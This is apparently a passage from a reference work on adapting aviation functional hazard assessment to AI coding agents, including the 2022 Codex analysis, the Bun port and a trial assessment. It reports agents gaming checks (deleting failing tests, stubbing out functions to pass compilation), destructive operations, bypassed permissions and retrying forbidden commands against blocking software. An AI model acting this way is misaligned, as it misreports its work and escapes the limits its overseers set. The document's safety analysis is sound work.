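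Naming agentic coding as the intended function only partly defines correct operation. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent deletes the test. The agent has worked correctly if its function is to make tests pass, but not if its function is to repair the program. "Agentic coding" could mean either function, so it does not meet the condition on correct operation until someone chooses between them.

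Bloomfield and Rushby observe that AI systems often have no explicit functional requirements, which leaves no basis for assurance. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, see a similar difficulty for HAZOP, a method that looks for ways a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. They think the idea of deviation works for conventional systems because their tight scope makes it easier to define what they are deviating from. They leave the question of how to apply it to general-purpose models to further research.

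Taken literally, though, the objection goes too far. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* imagines a metal rod that meets a safety standard for use in a car. Using the same rod without the standard would be unwise, but the car would be just as safe, because harm does not depend on whether anyone has written a rule against it.

Bloomfield and Rushby's definition of failure is also wider than the FAA's. It covers departures from behaviour that people implicitly expect as well as from behaviour they have specified. Under their definition, an agent that deletes a folder when the user asks it to rename a file has failed, even if nobody wrote a rule about folders. Harm from a missing requirement could also be a failure condition under the FAA's terms, because the FAA counts a mistake in the requirements as an error, and errors as well as failures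 can cause failure conditions.

A weaker form of the objection still holds. People often notice an implicit expectation only when something violates it, whereas an FHA has to list failures before design. The HAZOP guide words omission, commission, too much, and other than help a little. For "make the change the user asked for", an analyst can use them to list four failures before anyone builds the agent: it changes nothing, changes something nobody mentioned, changes too much, or makes the wrong change. Grading these failures is harder, because the severity of a wrong change depends on what the software does.

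### Too many uses to list

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that a system's risk depends on the conditions in which it operates. Nobody has defined those conditions for general models that handle text and images, so the number of applications, and therefore of risks, makes evaluating these models "intractable".

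Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that analysts can predict the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and its environment, but that for a large language model they would have to consider every function anyone might ask of it and every environment in which anyone might deploy it. The UK Ministry of Defence's warning that an incomplete functional description may leave the list of hazards incomplete would then fully apply. This is an objection to both the condition on bounded operation and the condition that everything relevant to safety traces to a listed function.

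Assessing only a targeted capability such as coding lets an assessor ignore others, such as writing poetry, but does little to narrow the settings in which a failure could occur. Khlaaf gives 17 sample areas of application, from conservation to defence, and people write software in all of them. The same calculation error could spoil a school timetable or a drug dose. An assessor who grades "loss of correct coding" without knowing what the software does could defend any severity class from no safety effect to catastrophic.

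The car industry has met a milder version of this problem. Its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a maker analyse a component separately from any particular vehicle, as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on such an analysis for a flat electric motor. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the back axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. Analysing all these arrangements is more complex than analysing one actual design, even though the motor does the same simple thing in each.

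Khlaaf responds to this problem by proposing a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model that companies will deploy in many domains, rather than assessing the general model first. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, and there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf considers it unproductive, and contrary to established safety practice, to presume that evaluators must begin with all conceivable tasks. Separate assessments address the problem for products, but they do not provide a single assessment of the model.

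Narrowing the use can also remove hazards. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a medical advice system has no need to query its underlying language model about how to make chemical weapons or hacking tools, and that its makers should prevent it from doing so. The maker of a coding agent could also block queries about chemical weapons. Blocking queries about hacking would be harder because ordinary software work includes looking for weaknesses in software, so choosing coding as the intended function does little to remove that hazard.

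### Harm when the capability works as asked

Another objection grants that someone could write a good function statement and holds that the assessment would still miss some of the worst outcomes:

1. An FHA looks for ways in which a function can be lost or go wrong.
2. Some of the worst harm a coding model could do, such as writing the software for an attack on a power grid, would happen when it did exactly what the user asked.
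3. Aviation's safety assessment excludes sabotage from the outside events it covers.
4. Therefore an FHA of agentic coding would leave these outcomes out.

Some harm of this kind involves no malice. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete every account that nobody has used for a year, forgetting that some customers log in only every two years to renew their contracts. The agent follows the instruction correctly, and those customers lose their records.

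A function-first method can catch this. The UK Ministry of Defence tells analysts to ask what hazards come with the normal performance of each function, as well as with its absence, degradation, mistiming or incorrect operation. McDermid and colleagues report that engineers long assumed, implicitly, that a system working as intended was safe, but that the car industry now addresses the concern explicitly as "safety of the intended function". An analyst examining the normal operation of "delete the records the user specifies" would probably ask for a preview of the records and a way to restore them. The first premise is therefore true of the FAA's definition of an FHA, which covers malfunctions and failures to function as intended, but not of every analysis by function.

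Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into a functional hazard assessment. Aviation handles attacks through a separate process, for which the FAA refers readers to RTCA's security standards. This separation is workable because attacking an aircraft usually means interfering with its systems, which its normal users have no reason to do. A coding agent, however, might receive the request "find a way into this server" from the server's owner, who wants to test its defences, or from a thief. The harm depends on who is asking, much as the harm from brake loss depends on the phase of flight. Engineers can distinguish landing from taxiing, but an agent may have little evidence about who is making the request.

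McDermid and colleagues think Google DeepMind's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as fully automating cyber-attacks, are best compared to what aviation calls particular risks, and are neither hazards nor failure modes. Particular risks are events with far-reaching consequences, such as an engine bursting and cutting power, hydraulic and fuel lines. Aircraft makers analyse them separately and combine the results with the FHA. Misuse of coding ability would need a separate analysis too, so the objection limits what an FHA can cover but doesn't show that an FHA is useless for accidents.

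### Whether safety belongs to the model or the deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that trying to build a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Applied to FHA, their argument implies that nobody can give a severity class to a model or to a capability it was trained for, because severity depends on who uses the output, for what, and with what safeguards, and the developer does not settle those facts during training.

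Habli and colleagues reach a similar view from safety engineering. A model can help an amateur make a biological weapon only if there is an amateur with hostile aims and access to the necessary resources. The general-purpose model does not have the capability to produce harm on its own, and they think developers' capability thresholds often mix facts about society with facts about the model.

Context also affects how to interpret test results. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to get past a model's safeguards may succeed tens of percent of the time, while traditional safety targets can be one unsafe failure per million hours or lower. Whether that gap is alarming depends on what the model is for, which developers' frameworks largely leave out.

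Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its deployment, so a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful. For example, if a developer trained a model to ask before deleting anything, every product built on it would benefit. Assessing products one at a time would also tend to miss the hazard that a fault in a shared model could affect many products at once. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed in the same way at the same time. An assessor looking at only one of those systems might reasonably grade its loss as minor.

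McDermid and colleagues want to join what they call upstream safety (work on the model) and downstream safety (work on the application). They propose that upstream work should produce "deviation classes", which are general ways models go wrong. Candidates include distributional shift, where the conditions of use differ from the training data, and reward hacking, where a model scores well on a measure without doing the intended work. The engineers of each application would then ask how each class could appear in their setting.

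Engineers working on a self-driving car might ask whether the differences between French and German roads could lead to an unsafe path. They might then ask whether signs that look the same in both countries are also the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. An agent that deletes a failing test is reward hacking. Engineers who maintain payment software could ask what would happen if their agent deleted the test that checks for duplicate charges.

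Under this arrangement, the intended function comes from the product, and the model's developer lists possible failures. The developer uses the targeted capability to decide which deviations to look for first, not as the intended function. The condition on correct operation becomes easier to meet because it applies to the payment software and its tests. The condition that the statement be written before design is met for the product but not for the model, which already exists.

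McDermid and colleagues call their deviation classes speculative and want a research programme to develop them. They also consider classical safety work, which is largely manual, intractable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI, so they want software tools and perhaps AI models to search for deviations. Habli, McDermid, Jia, Hawkins and colleagues later proposed a combined safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Its linked parts cover the general-purpose model, models built for one purpose, the whole system, and ethics. The proposal shows where model tests would fit in the argument about an application, but it does not supply the missing severity classes.

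### Aircraft functions are broad too

One argument for treating a targeted capability as an intended function is that engineers already work with very broad functions. The UK Ministry of Defence's sample list for an aircraft has six: control thrust, control the flight path, determine orientation, determine heading and position, control the aircraft on the ground, and control the cabin environment. Nobody could design a part from "control the cabin environment" alone, yet it counts as a function. By the same reasoning, "write and change software" should not be ruled out for being too broad.

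An aircraft function and a targeted AI capability differ when engineers break them into parts. "Control the aircraft on the ground" includes slowing it down, which can be measured, so engineers can specify how much deceleration a given pedal position should produce. "Write and change software" splits into reading files, planning, editing, running commands and reporting back, but these are steps in the work, and the correct edit still depends on what the user wanted. Splitting by type of task, such as repairing faults, adding features or moving data, gives parts that are more like functions, but the list has no natural end.

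The argument shows that a broad label is acceptable at the top of a function list, but not that the lower levels will meet the condition on correct operation. It also doesn't address the bounds on use. Some kinds of task could meet both conditions. For example, engineers can check whether a model has followed the instruction "Upgrade this library without changing any of the program's results", at least for the inputs they try. An FHA could start with tasks of this type and exclude the rest of agentic coding, provided the product's maker states this limit and can enforce it.

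### Behaviour specifications as statements of intent

Developers now publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. One argument is that such a specification supplies the standard an FHA needs, because it records what the makers intended and a failure is a departure from that intent.

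A written specification is a good answer to the claim that nothing a model does can be a failure. A developer can write it before the later stages of training and use it to guide them, so it can also meet the condition that an intended function be defined in advance, though pretraining may already have given the network its abilities. Refusals are the clearest case. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, OpenAI said that one section was intended to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. With such a list, an assessor can classify a wrongful refusal as a loss of function and a wrongful answer as a malfunction.

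Most of what a coding agent does has little to do with refusals. McDermid and colleagues describe the Model Spec they examined as a set of objectives (such as benefiting humanity), rules (such as protecting people's privacy) and default behaviours. An assessor can check whether an agent protects privacy when it handles customer records, but none of these provisions determines whether a change to a tax calculation is right. A specification governs conduct across all uses, as a professional code does for an accountant, so someone still has to define the particular job. The specification also does not by itself limit the conditions of use, because the developer wants it to apply everywhere.

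Khlaaf's more basic criticism is that AI developers treat alignment with human values as a safety measure when it is a type of requirement. In safety engineering, a requirement expresses what the stakeholders want, while safety concerns the harm a system can do. Meeting well-intentioned requirements can itself cause harm that nobody explored.

This criticism applies to treating a model as safe because it complies with its specification, but not to using the specification as an input to an FHA. Aircraft makers also start an FHA from what they want the aircraft to do and then look for the harm. A behaviour specification used this way would need its own analysis of normal operation. It would also need provisions on what the model does without being asked, since a list of reasons for refusing requests does not cover that.

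### Products with a stated use

People use products built around models, and a product's maker can say what it is for. A coding agent's function might be "make the changes the user asks for in this project, and report them accurately". On this argument, an FHA should assess the product, so it doesn't matter that the underlying model has no defined function.

Work by Bloomfield and Rushby supports treating a targeted capability as an intended function. They class systems that use language models for a particular job, such as generating software, with systems that perform specific functions, and they think realistic hazard analysis of these systems is feasible, perhaps with new or revised methods. They suggest anticipating hazards by considering how an incompetent or malicious person would behave in a similar context. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who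 talked to it. Hostile users had it producing racist messages within a day, and Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated this.

For a coding agent, their suggestion means imagining a careless contractor with the same access. The contractor might overwrite a colleague's work, leave a password in a public file, or report success on tests that never ran. An analyst can list these hazards before the product exists. The method is weaker for mistakes that no human contractor would make.

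A product's function statement also depends on the user's request. Brakes respond to a command too, but a pedal moves along one line between two limits, so engineers can specify the right response for every position. Nobody can do that for everything a user might type. The statement meets the condition on correct operation only when the request is clear enough to check. It meets the condition on timing for the product's tools and permissions, but the model inside the product may be months old.

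An FHA would then set targets that the maker might be unable to show the product meets. Khlaaf points out that engineers cannot quantify new and unpredictable failures of AI systems as they have done for control equipment, which makes it hard to determine a tolerable risk for each hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby say that typical benchmark tests of AI systems are not statistically valid and cannot give assurance that a system meets such targets, although valid testing might suffice for systems that need only modest confidence. An FHA would still be useful for finding and ranking hazards, but its severity classes would no longer lead to a demonstrated failure rate.

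### Bounding the use with an operational design domain

Khlaaf uses operational design domains (ODDs) to bound an AI system's use, as do Bloomfield and Rushby. Assessors can then judge severity within the stated conditions, and the underlying model's open-endedness matters less.

Khlaaf's version is a checklist for describing one intended use. It has five categories:

- the application and its domain;
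- the users and other people involved, including the role of any human reviewer;
- the "vector", meaning the data, model, software or interface through which harm could arise;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race;
- the assets at stake, such as data, computing power and money.

Assessors have to consider every category they have defined, even where they see no risk. For an agent that maintains a shop's website, they would record that it works on live software, acts by running commands and can access the payment records, that one employee reviews its changes, and that some customers use screen readers. This would help them notice hazards they might miss if they described the function only as "agentic coding", such as a redesign that blind customers cannot use.

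The categories describe a setting, but by themselves they do not give the measurable limits that a driving domain can have, such as a maximum speed or minimum visibility. Someone or something also has to notice when the system leaves the domain, and Bloomfield and Rushby state explicitly that the equipment that recognises the domain needs its own assurance.

Bloomfield and Rushby's micro-ODDs are meant to simplify both the recognition and the response. A self-driving car would carry several conventionally engineered backup guards, each suited to one circumstance. In traffic, forward-looking radar could trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, cameras that look further ahead could reduce the speed, without using AI. A separate detector would identify the current circumstance and select the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this task to be rather simple and think engineers could conceivably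 build the detector without AI. They want fewer false alarms and less disruptive interventions than a single crude guard would give.

A coding agent's circumstances might be working on a disposable copy of the program, reading from the live database, and changing the live database. Ordinary software can usually tell which computer and account a command involves, so it could allow almost anything on the copy, block changes while the agent is reading, and require a person's approval for changes to the live database. A domain like "only harmless programs" has no such boundary for software to check.

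The ODD therefore answers the objection about countless uses only for limits that someone can check. It meets the condition on bounded operation when those limits concern computers, accounts and data. A car may leave its domain because fog forms or because it drives into fog, whereas an agent can leave by changing its own conditions as it works. For instance, it might install a program or connect to another computer, and each step may look like a reasonable part of the task.

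### Uncommanded operation and the list of granted tools

Uncommanded operation shows most clearly what a function list has to do. The FAA's guidance mentions unwanted movement of a door or a thrust reverser, which redirects engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Either can hurt people working on the ground. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of a radar that transmits unexpectedly because an interlock has failed. Engineers know what these acts would be before they know what might cause them, because the hardware limits the possibilities. A door can open or close, and a radar can transmit. The analysis can therefore concentrate on when these acts would be dangerous.

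A coding agent is limited by the model's abilities, the tools the product gives it, and the files, accounts and networks those tools can reach. The tools and access are the more promising limits because people choose them.

The term "uncommanded" must first be defined for an agent. A pilot who presses a brake pedal commands only braking, but a user who types "fix the login page" leaves the agent to choose many steps that the user did not request individually. A workable test uses the authorised scope, the set of actions, systems and data that a user or operator has permitted. An act is uncommanded if it falls outside that scope, or if it falls inside but does not serve the request, such as rewriting an unrelated page. The second kind may be harder for an observer to recognise.

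The list of granted tools has several advantages as a substitute for the function list. The product's maker can write it before release, it is finite, and ordinary software can enforce it. An analyst can also go through it as in an FHA, asking of each tool what would happen if it were missing, late, wrong or active without a request. How well this works depends on the tool:

| Granted tool | Example of uncommanded use | What limits the effect |
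|---|---|---|
| Read files in one project folder | Reading a file that the task does not need | The contents of the folder |
| Run the project's tests | Running them while they slow down a shared computer | The tests, if the agent cannot edit them |
| Send a proposed change to a reviewer | Proposing a change that nobody wanted | The reviewer's attention |
| Run any command on the user's computer | Anything the user could do by typing | The permissions of the user's account |

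The first three entries resemble functions, and an analyst could grade their failures. The fourth allows a very wide range of acts, so the analyst would do better to list the things that commands from that account can damage, such as the customer database, the backups and the company's published software, and grade the loss or corruption of each. This is closer to the FAA's analysis of pressure bottles and batteries than to its analysis of functions.

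Examining combinations of functions adds to the work. The FAA wants applicants to examine each function of a system together with its others, because several malfunctions at once can be worse than one. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Some tools are harmless alone but harmful together. For example, an agent that can read private files and fetch web pages can leak a file's contents by putting them in the address of a page it requests, without either tool failing.

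An agent can also gain access to more systems while it works. It may find a password in a project folder and use it to reach a database that was not on its tool list. An aircraft's brakes, by contrast, do not gain control of the radio when they malfunction. The tool list therefore reliably limits what the agent can reach only if the company has set up the database so that the password would not work for the agent.

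Even a complete and enforced tool list does not specify when the agent should use each tool, so it cannot meet the condition on correct operation. The list can largely meet the conditions on timing and bounded operation for a product, and it makes tracing possible for narrow tools. An assessor would have to combine it with a statement of the product's purpose, which is strongest on correct operation and weakest on bounds.

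The software that enforces the list is a better candidate for a conventional FHA than the agent. "Block every change outside the project folder" is an intended function that engineers can check and bound, and they can write it before design begins. The software can fail by letting a forbidden change through or by blocking a permitted one. The severity of letting a forbidden change through depends on what is outside the folder.

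The probability that a forbidden change gets through depends on how many times the agent tries. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden change in one task out of 1,000, and the blocking software wrongly allows one forbidden command in 10,000. If the agent makes a single attempt, a forbidden change gets through in about one task in ten million. If it responds to each refusal by trying another command, up to 100 in all, at least one will get through about 1% of the time, even if every command has the same independent chance. The rate is then about one task in 100,000, and it would be higher if the agent's programming skill helped it find gaps in the software.

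Under the FAA's rule on independence, an assessor could count the agent's good behaviour and the blocking software as two separate protections only with evidence that a misbehaving agent would not also defeat the software.

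## The 2022 hazard analysis of OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI carried out a largely traditional hazard analysis of Codex, a language model with a targeted capability. The company had trained the model further on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. (OpenAI later reused the name Codex for other coding products.) People could use the model through an API, which is an interface for other programs, or through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the analysis, which Khlaaf worked on at OpenAI before her 2023 paper for Trail of Bits.

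"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" covers only models that developers have specifically trained to write code. It excludes models that pick up some coding ability from a small share of code in their training data. The paper acknowledges that this distinction is not strict. The distinction is harder to apply in 2026, because frontier models are general models that their developers have also trained intensively to write code.

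### Capabilities before hazards

Unlike aircraft makers, the Codex team started with a finished model, measured what it could do, and then looked for hazards. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that this order "may seem counter-intuitive". They chose it because a traditional risk assessment relies on existing knowledge of what the proposed system can do, where its limits lie and how it fails. Brake engineers have that knowledge before they design a new brake, but in 2022 nobody had it for language models.

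The team needed a trained model to test, so the analysis did not meet the condition that a function statement exist before design. The results could still affect how OpenAI offered the model to users, and many of the controls the team proposed apply at that stage.

Existing measures were based on properties of the generated code, such as the number of paths through it or its running time. Khlaaf and colleagues considered these measures irrelevant without a specification to compare the code with, so they graded the requests by difficulty instead. This gave them a standard of correct operation for each request, provided that the user could state requirements clearly. Even then, changing one word in a request often determined whether Codex answered correctly. The grading was qualitative, and a human expert had to interpret the model's output.

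| Attribute | What the task demands | What Codex could do |
|---|---|---|
| Variable interdependencies | Tracking how several values in a program affect one another | Encouraging results with two or three; trouble with four or more |
| Temporal reasoning | Making sure that a bad state never occurs, or that a program eventually reaches its goal | Fairly good on short, narrow requests, such as preventing division by zero; failed on complex, unusual ones |
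| Concurrency | Coordinating processes that run at the same time | No correct solutions where the processes had to be synchronised |
| Nondeterminism | Writing programs whose output can vary between runs | Good at small tasks, such as generating random numbers; useful but imperfect standard code for machine learning |
| High-level specification | Working out a program's structure from a statement of its purpose | Best within one function or module; trouble across several |
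| Hyperproperties | Guaranteeing how information flows, so that secret inputs do not affect public outputs | So far out of reach that the team found it hard to devise a test |

A delivery charge that depends on weight and distance would be within the range where Codex did well, but adding the customer's membership and the day of the week could be enough to make it fail. Codex could also often solve common exercises but failed on unusual requests that were no more abstract. Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that it could not handle the requirements for a whole system, such as an aircraft.

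### Sources of hazard and the decision rule

The team then searched for hazards under six headings:

- applications, from health care to safety-critical systems;
- alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour accords with what the user intends;
- the design and implementation of the system, including its interface and documentation;
- regulation and law;
- defence and security;
- economic and environmental effects.

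The analysis is closer to a preliminary system hazard analysis, to which Khlaaf and colleagues compare it, than to a functional hazard assessment. It did not require asking what happens when the function "write code" is lost or goes wrong, so it could include harm from code that works exactly as requested and hazards that no malfunction causes, such as the loss of programming jobs. But it offers no procedure for showing that its list of hazards is complete.

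Khlaaf and colleagues thought that the standard severity definitions could not accommodate the new kinds of harm, so they wrote their own four categories:

1. Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, direct harm, loss of the system, or irreversible and significant environmental damage.
2. Critical: permanent partial disability; injuries, manipulation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; or an error with serious consequences for many people.
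3. Major: injury to a few people, or an error with serious consequences for them.
4. Minor: injury or error with no long-term harm.

One problem with the wider definitions is that "direct harm" includes emotional injury and property damage, so a literal reader could put an abusive message in the same category as a death.

Khlaaf and colleagues adapted their probability scale from a US Department of Defense standard: frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) and improbable (E). They say numerical estimates were not always possible for such a new system, and that they used the capability results to help assign the letters. The worked examples have no unit of exposure like aviation's flight hour, so "improbable" could mean improbable per request, per user or over the life of the product.

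The category and the letter together give the verdict:

| Severity | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2 Critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3 Major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
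| 4 Minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. "Undesirable" means upper management decides whether to accept the risk, and "with review" means management reviews the risk.

### Three worked ratings

Khlaaf and colleagues published three sample rows from the assessment.

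| Hazard | Before controls | Main controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| State actors or others build weapons or aerospace systems more easily | 1E, acceptable with review | Limits on the rate of requests and on generating helper functions | 3E, acceptable with review |
| Codex writes code with built-in bias | 2B, unacceptable | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, better-chosen data | 2C, undesirable |
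| Codex adds bugs when the user's code already has some | 2B, unacceptable | Automatic code checks, further training, documentation | 2C, undesirable |

In the bias example, Codex writes a program that sorts people by gender and assumes there are only two. In the example about bugs, a programmer uses Copilot to improve software that contains a subtle mistake. Copilot adds code with similar flaws, and the finished program exposes its users' private data. Without controls, either hazard would have required OpenAI to stop operations. The controls lower each rating by one letter, to 2C, which moves the decision to upper management. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that how much any control reduces a risk is unknown until someone evaluates it, so the 2C ratings are expected rather than measured.

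For weapons, by contrast, the controls lower the severity from catastrophic to major and leave the probability at E. One would expect a limit on requests to make success rarer, not to make a finished weapon less deadly. The verdict is the same at either severity.

Khlaaf and colleagues also list open-ended use as a separate hazard, since people might use a code-suggestion feature to get general, non-code output from the underlying language model. They propose looking for outputs that contain no code and, in the longer term, tying the model's output to the grammar of programming languages. Both measures would use software to partly enforce the limits of the targeted capability. They suited a model that completed code, but a coding agent has to discuss plans and report results in ordinary language, so the absence of code no longer suggests misuse. Checking for outputs without code would also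 miss harmful code.

### How the weapons rating expires

The weapons row is rated E for one reason: Codex could not write code "beyond tightly specified, constrained problem instances or narrow tasks". Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk "may increase as the model advances". Under their own rule, a better model changes the verdict while the hazard, the users and the severity stay the same:

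- At 1E, the risk is acceptable with management review.
- At 1D, it is undesirable, and upper management has to decide.
- At 1C, it is unacceptable, and the company has to stop operations.

With the proposed controls, the risk would still be acceptable with review at 3D and would become undesirable at 3C. But one of those controls limits generating helper functions (small pieces of code that other code calls), and a coding agent could hardly do its ordinary work under that limit.

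Coding models have since handled projects far larger than a single module. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner alone supervised up to 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude model at a time, and the whole test suite passed on six platforms 11 days after the work began. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the program would have needed about a year.

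Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source. In July 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust files and the number of a Bun version that was not yet on general release. This independently confirms that the new version was in use, but not how long the work took or what it cost.

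The port is weaker evidence about weapons than its size suggests. The old program served as an extremely detailed specification, and the tests, which made more than a million individual checks, did not depend on the programming language. Sumner also spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before any code was written, and he had two further instances review each change. Turning a statement of purpose into a working guidance system is a different task. But after the port, an assessor can no longer argue that a model cannot work across many modules. To keep the E rating, the assessor would need new evidence, such as a test on high-level specifications, or would have to rely on obstacles outside the software, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials.

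The Codex analysis shows that a hazard analysis can be based on a capability. The team used its measurements to justify each probability and decide which risks to control. In aviation, probabilities are targets that the design must meet. The Codex team instead based the probability of catastrophe on what the model could not yet do, so every improvement in the targeted capability made the rating less reliable. The severity category stays valid longer, because a weapon kills people regardless of who wrote its software.

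Khlaaf and colleagues partly anticipated this. To verify the controls in the weapons row, they call for evaluating Codex's capabilities throughout the life of the product. They could also have named a test result that would move the rating from E to D, such as success on a task that spans several modules, but the published row doesn't include one. Without that or a dependable forecast of capabilities, a company could keep using an old rating after the reason for it no longer held.

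### Hazards that came with agents

None of the hazards that Khlaaf and colleagues published involves a model deleting files or exceeding its permissions, which is reasonable for a system that only suggested code. The Bun port had different problems because its models could run commands. About two minutes into the main translation, instances sharing a workspace began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's changes, and Sumner had to forbid them. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, or translate into runnable form. Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the instruction but left the program without those functions. Sumner responded by changing the reviewers' instructions.

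Passing the tests did not rule out failures either. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a check that runs in every version of a Zig program but is left out of the released version of a Rust program. The check also did some necessary work, which the released Rust program therefore skipped.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) listed such hazards from users' reports in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*. They collected 16,586 issues from the public GitHub pages of 13 models and coding tools. Three language models voted on which were relevant, leaving 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures in normal use, with no attacker. The reviewers sorted the failures into 33 types of risk and rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. They rated 326, about 60%, as high or critical.

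The most frequent failures were violations of the user's constraints, destructive operations and bypassed permissions. There were 134 reports of destructive operations and 100 of bypassed permissions. Neither type appeared in any of the 185 research papers that Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed for comparison, so a hazard list compiled from those papers alone would have missed both.

The severity grades do not carry over to other scales. Al Hasan and Biswas count an unnecessary cloud-computing bill of $2,400 as critical, but on the FAA's scale it would have no safety effect. The study is better evidence of which hazards exist than of how often they occur. Its reports cannot be used to calculate a probability, because nobody knows how many sessions went well and users have more reason to report serious failures.

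The cloud bill also shows why a capability score is a poor guide to this kind of harm. The agent set up the database the developer asked for, but on an expensive plan, and the developer found out six months later. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for "harmful success", in which an agent completes a harmless task but causes unintended damage on the way. Frontier agents completed over 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% both successfully and safely. If those averages describe the same attempts, about three in five completed tasks caused harm. The tasks were selected to expose this failure, so these rates do not apply to everyday use. They still suggest that an assessor repeating the 2022 procedure would have to measure side effects as well as ability.

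### Other starting points for analysing coding models

Chen, Su and Cummings (2025), in *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks*, started from one safety-critical use, path planning, which finds a route around obstacles for a robot, drone or car. They asked six models to write code for three well-known planning methods and ran it on three maps of increasing difficulty. They could define correct operation, which required the path to start and end in the right places, stay on the map and keep a set distance from every obstacle.

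Five of the six models produced working code for Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route. None did so for the Voronoi method, which keeps the route as far from obstacles as possible. For a third method, which explores at random, success on the hardest map ranged from 16% with GPT-4o's code to 100% with Grok 3's, while Gemini's code was unusable. Chen and colleagues traced each kind of error from its source through a mechanism to an outcome, for instance from a coding mistake to a path through an obstacle to a crash. They counted untidy code as a source because engineers who cannot follow it are more likely to make mistakes when they change it.

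Here the application defined the function, which made the hazards much easier to trace than those of "write code". However, Chen and colleagues note that newer models will need re-evaluation, and that a planning error matters less in a small delivery robot than in an aircraft with limited fuel. A new model or a new use would therefore require a new analysis.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines the organisation around a coding agent at a generic frontier laboratory, reconstructed from public documents. It applies STPA and two related methods, one for early concepts and one for how everyday variations in work combine. It finds that an otherwise sound control can fail because monitoring or intervention comes too late, and that routine variation can gradually weaken safeguards and make them less independent, neither of which a higher coding score would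 reveal. Because the scenario is a reconstruction, the study identifies hazards that real laboratories should check for but does not establish that any particular laboratory has them.

Outsiders rely on reconstructions partly because they cannot see how developers analyse hazards internally. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that developers describe or reference their method in their published safety frameworks. It suggests that a company with no structured method have one or two people try STPA on a single threat. People who already work in system safety would need a few weeks of training first.

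## A trial functional hazard assessment of a coding agent

The assessment below is this reference's own illustration of taking a coding agent through the steps aircraft makers use. No developer, regulator or panel of experts has reviewed it. Wasson and colleagues needed six people and several meetings to agree on four functions for an air taxi, so another assessor could easily grade some of these failures one class higher or lower.

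Fadiaw, Dubois and colleagues (2021) note in *Consistency Process of Systems Engineering (SE) and Safety Analysis (SA) activities* that SAE's guidelines also call for a list of assumptions to be checked later in development. The trial's assumptions are in its descriptions of the settings.

### The function, the failure words and the settings

The agent's function is to make the software changes a user asks for, with the tools granted. It has five sub-functions:

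1. Read the code and the instructions.
2. Edit files.
3. Run commands and tests.
4. Install outside packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people publish.
5. Report what it did.

Nearly every coding task goes through most of these steps, so the list is usable, though it does not determine which edit is correct. Fadiaw and colleagues also quote a checklist from ARP4754A, SAE's companion guide to aircraft development, that reviewers use to check whether each required behaviour needs a matching prohibited one. For editing, the pair is easy to write, since the agent should edit the files that the change needs and no others. For running commands, the prohibited behaviour includes everything the computer can do that the task does not call for, which nobody can list in full.

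The trial considers four kinds of failure for each sub-function: not done, done wrongly, done when not asked, and wrong with no sign to the user. The last resembles what the FAA calls a latent failure, which nobody detects and which triggers no warning when it occurs.

An aircraft goes through its phases in a known order, and engineers know roughly how long each one lasts. Coding has no such sequence, so the trial uses four settings instead, each with one concrete example:

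- Hobby project: one person writes a game on their own computer, keeps a copy and watches the agent work.
- Company production systems: the agent changes the live software of an online shop. An engineer looks over the changes, and the shop keeps backups that the agent cannot reach.
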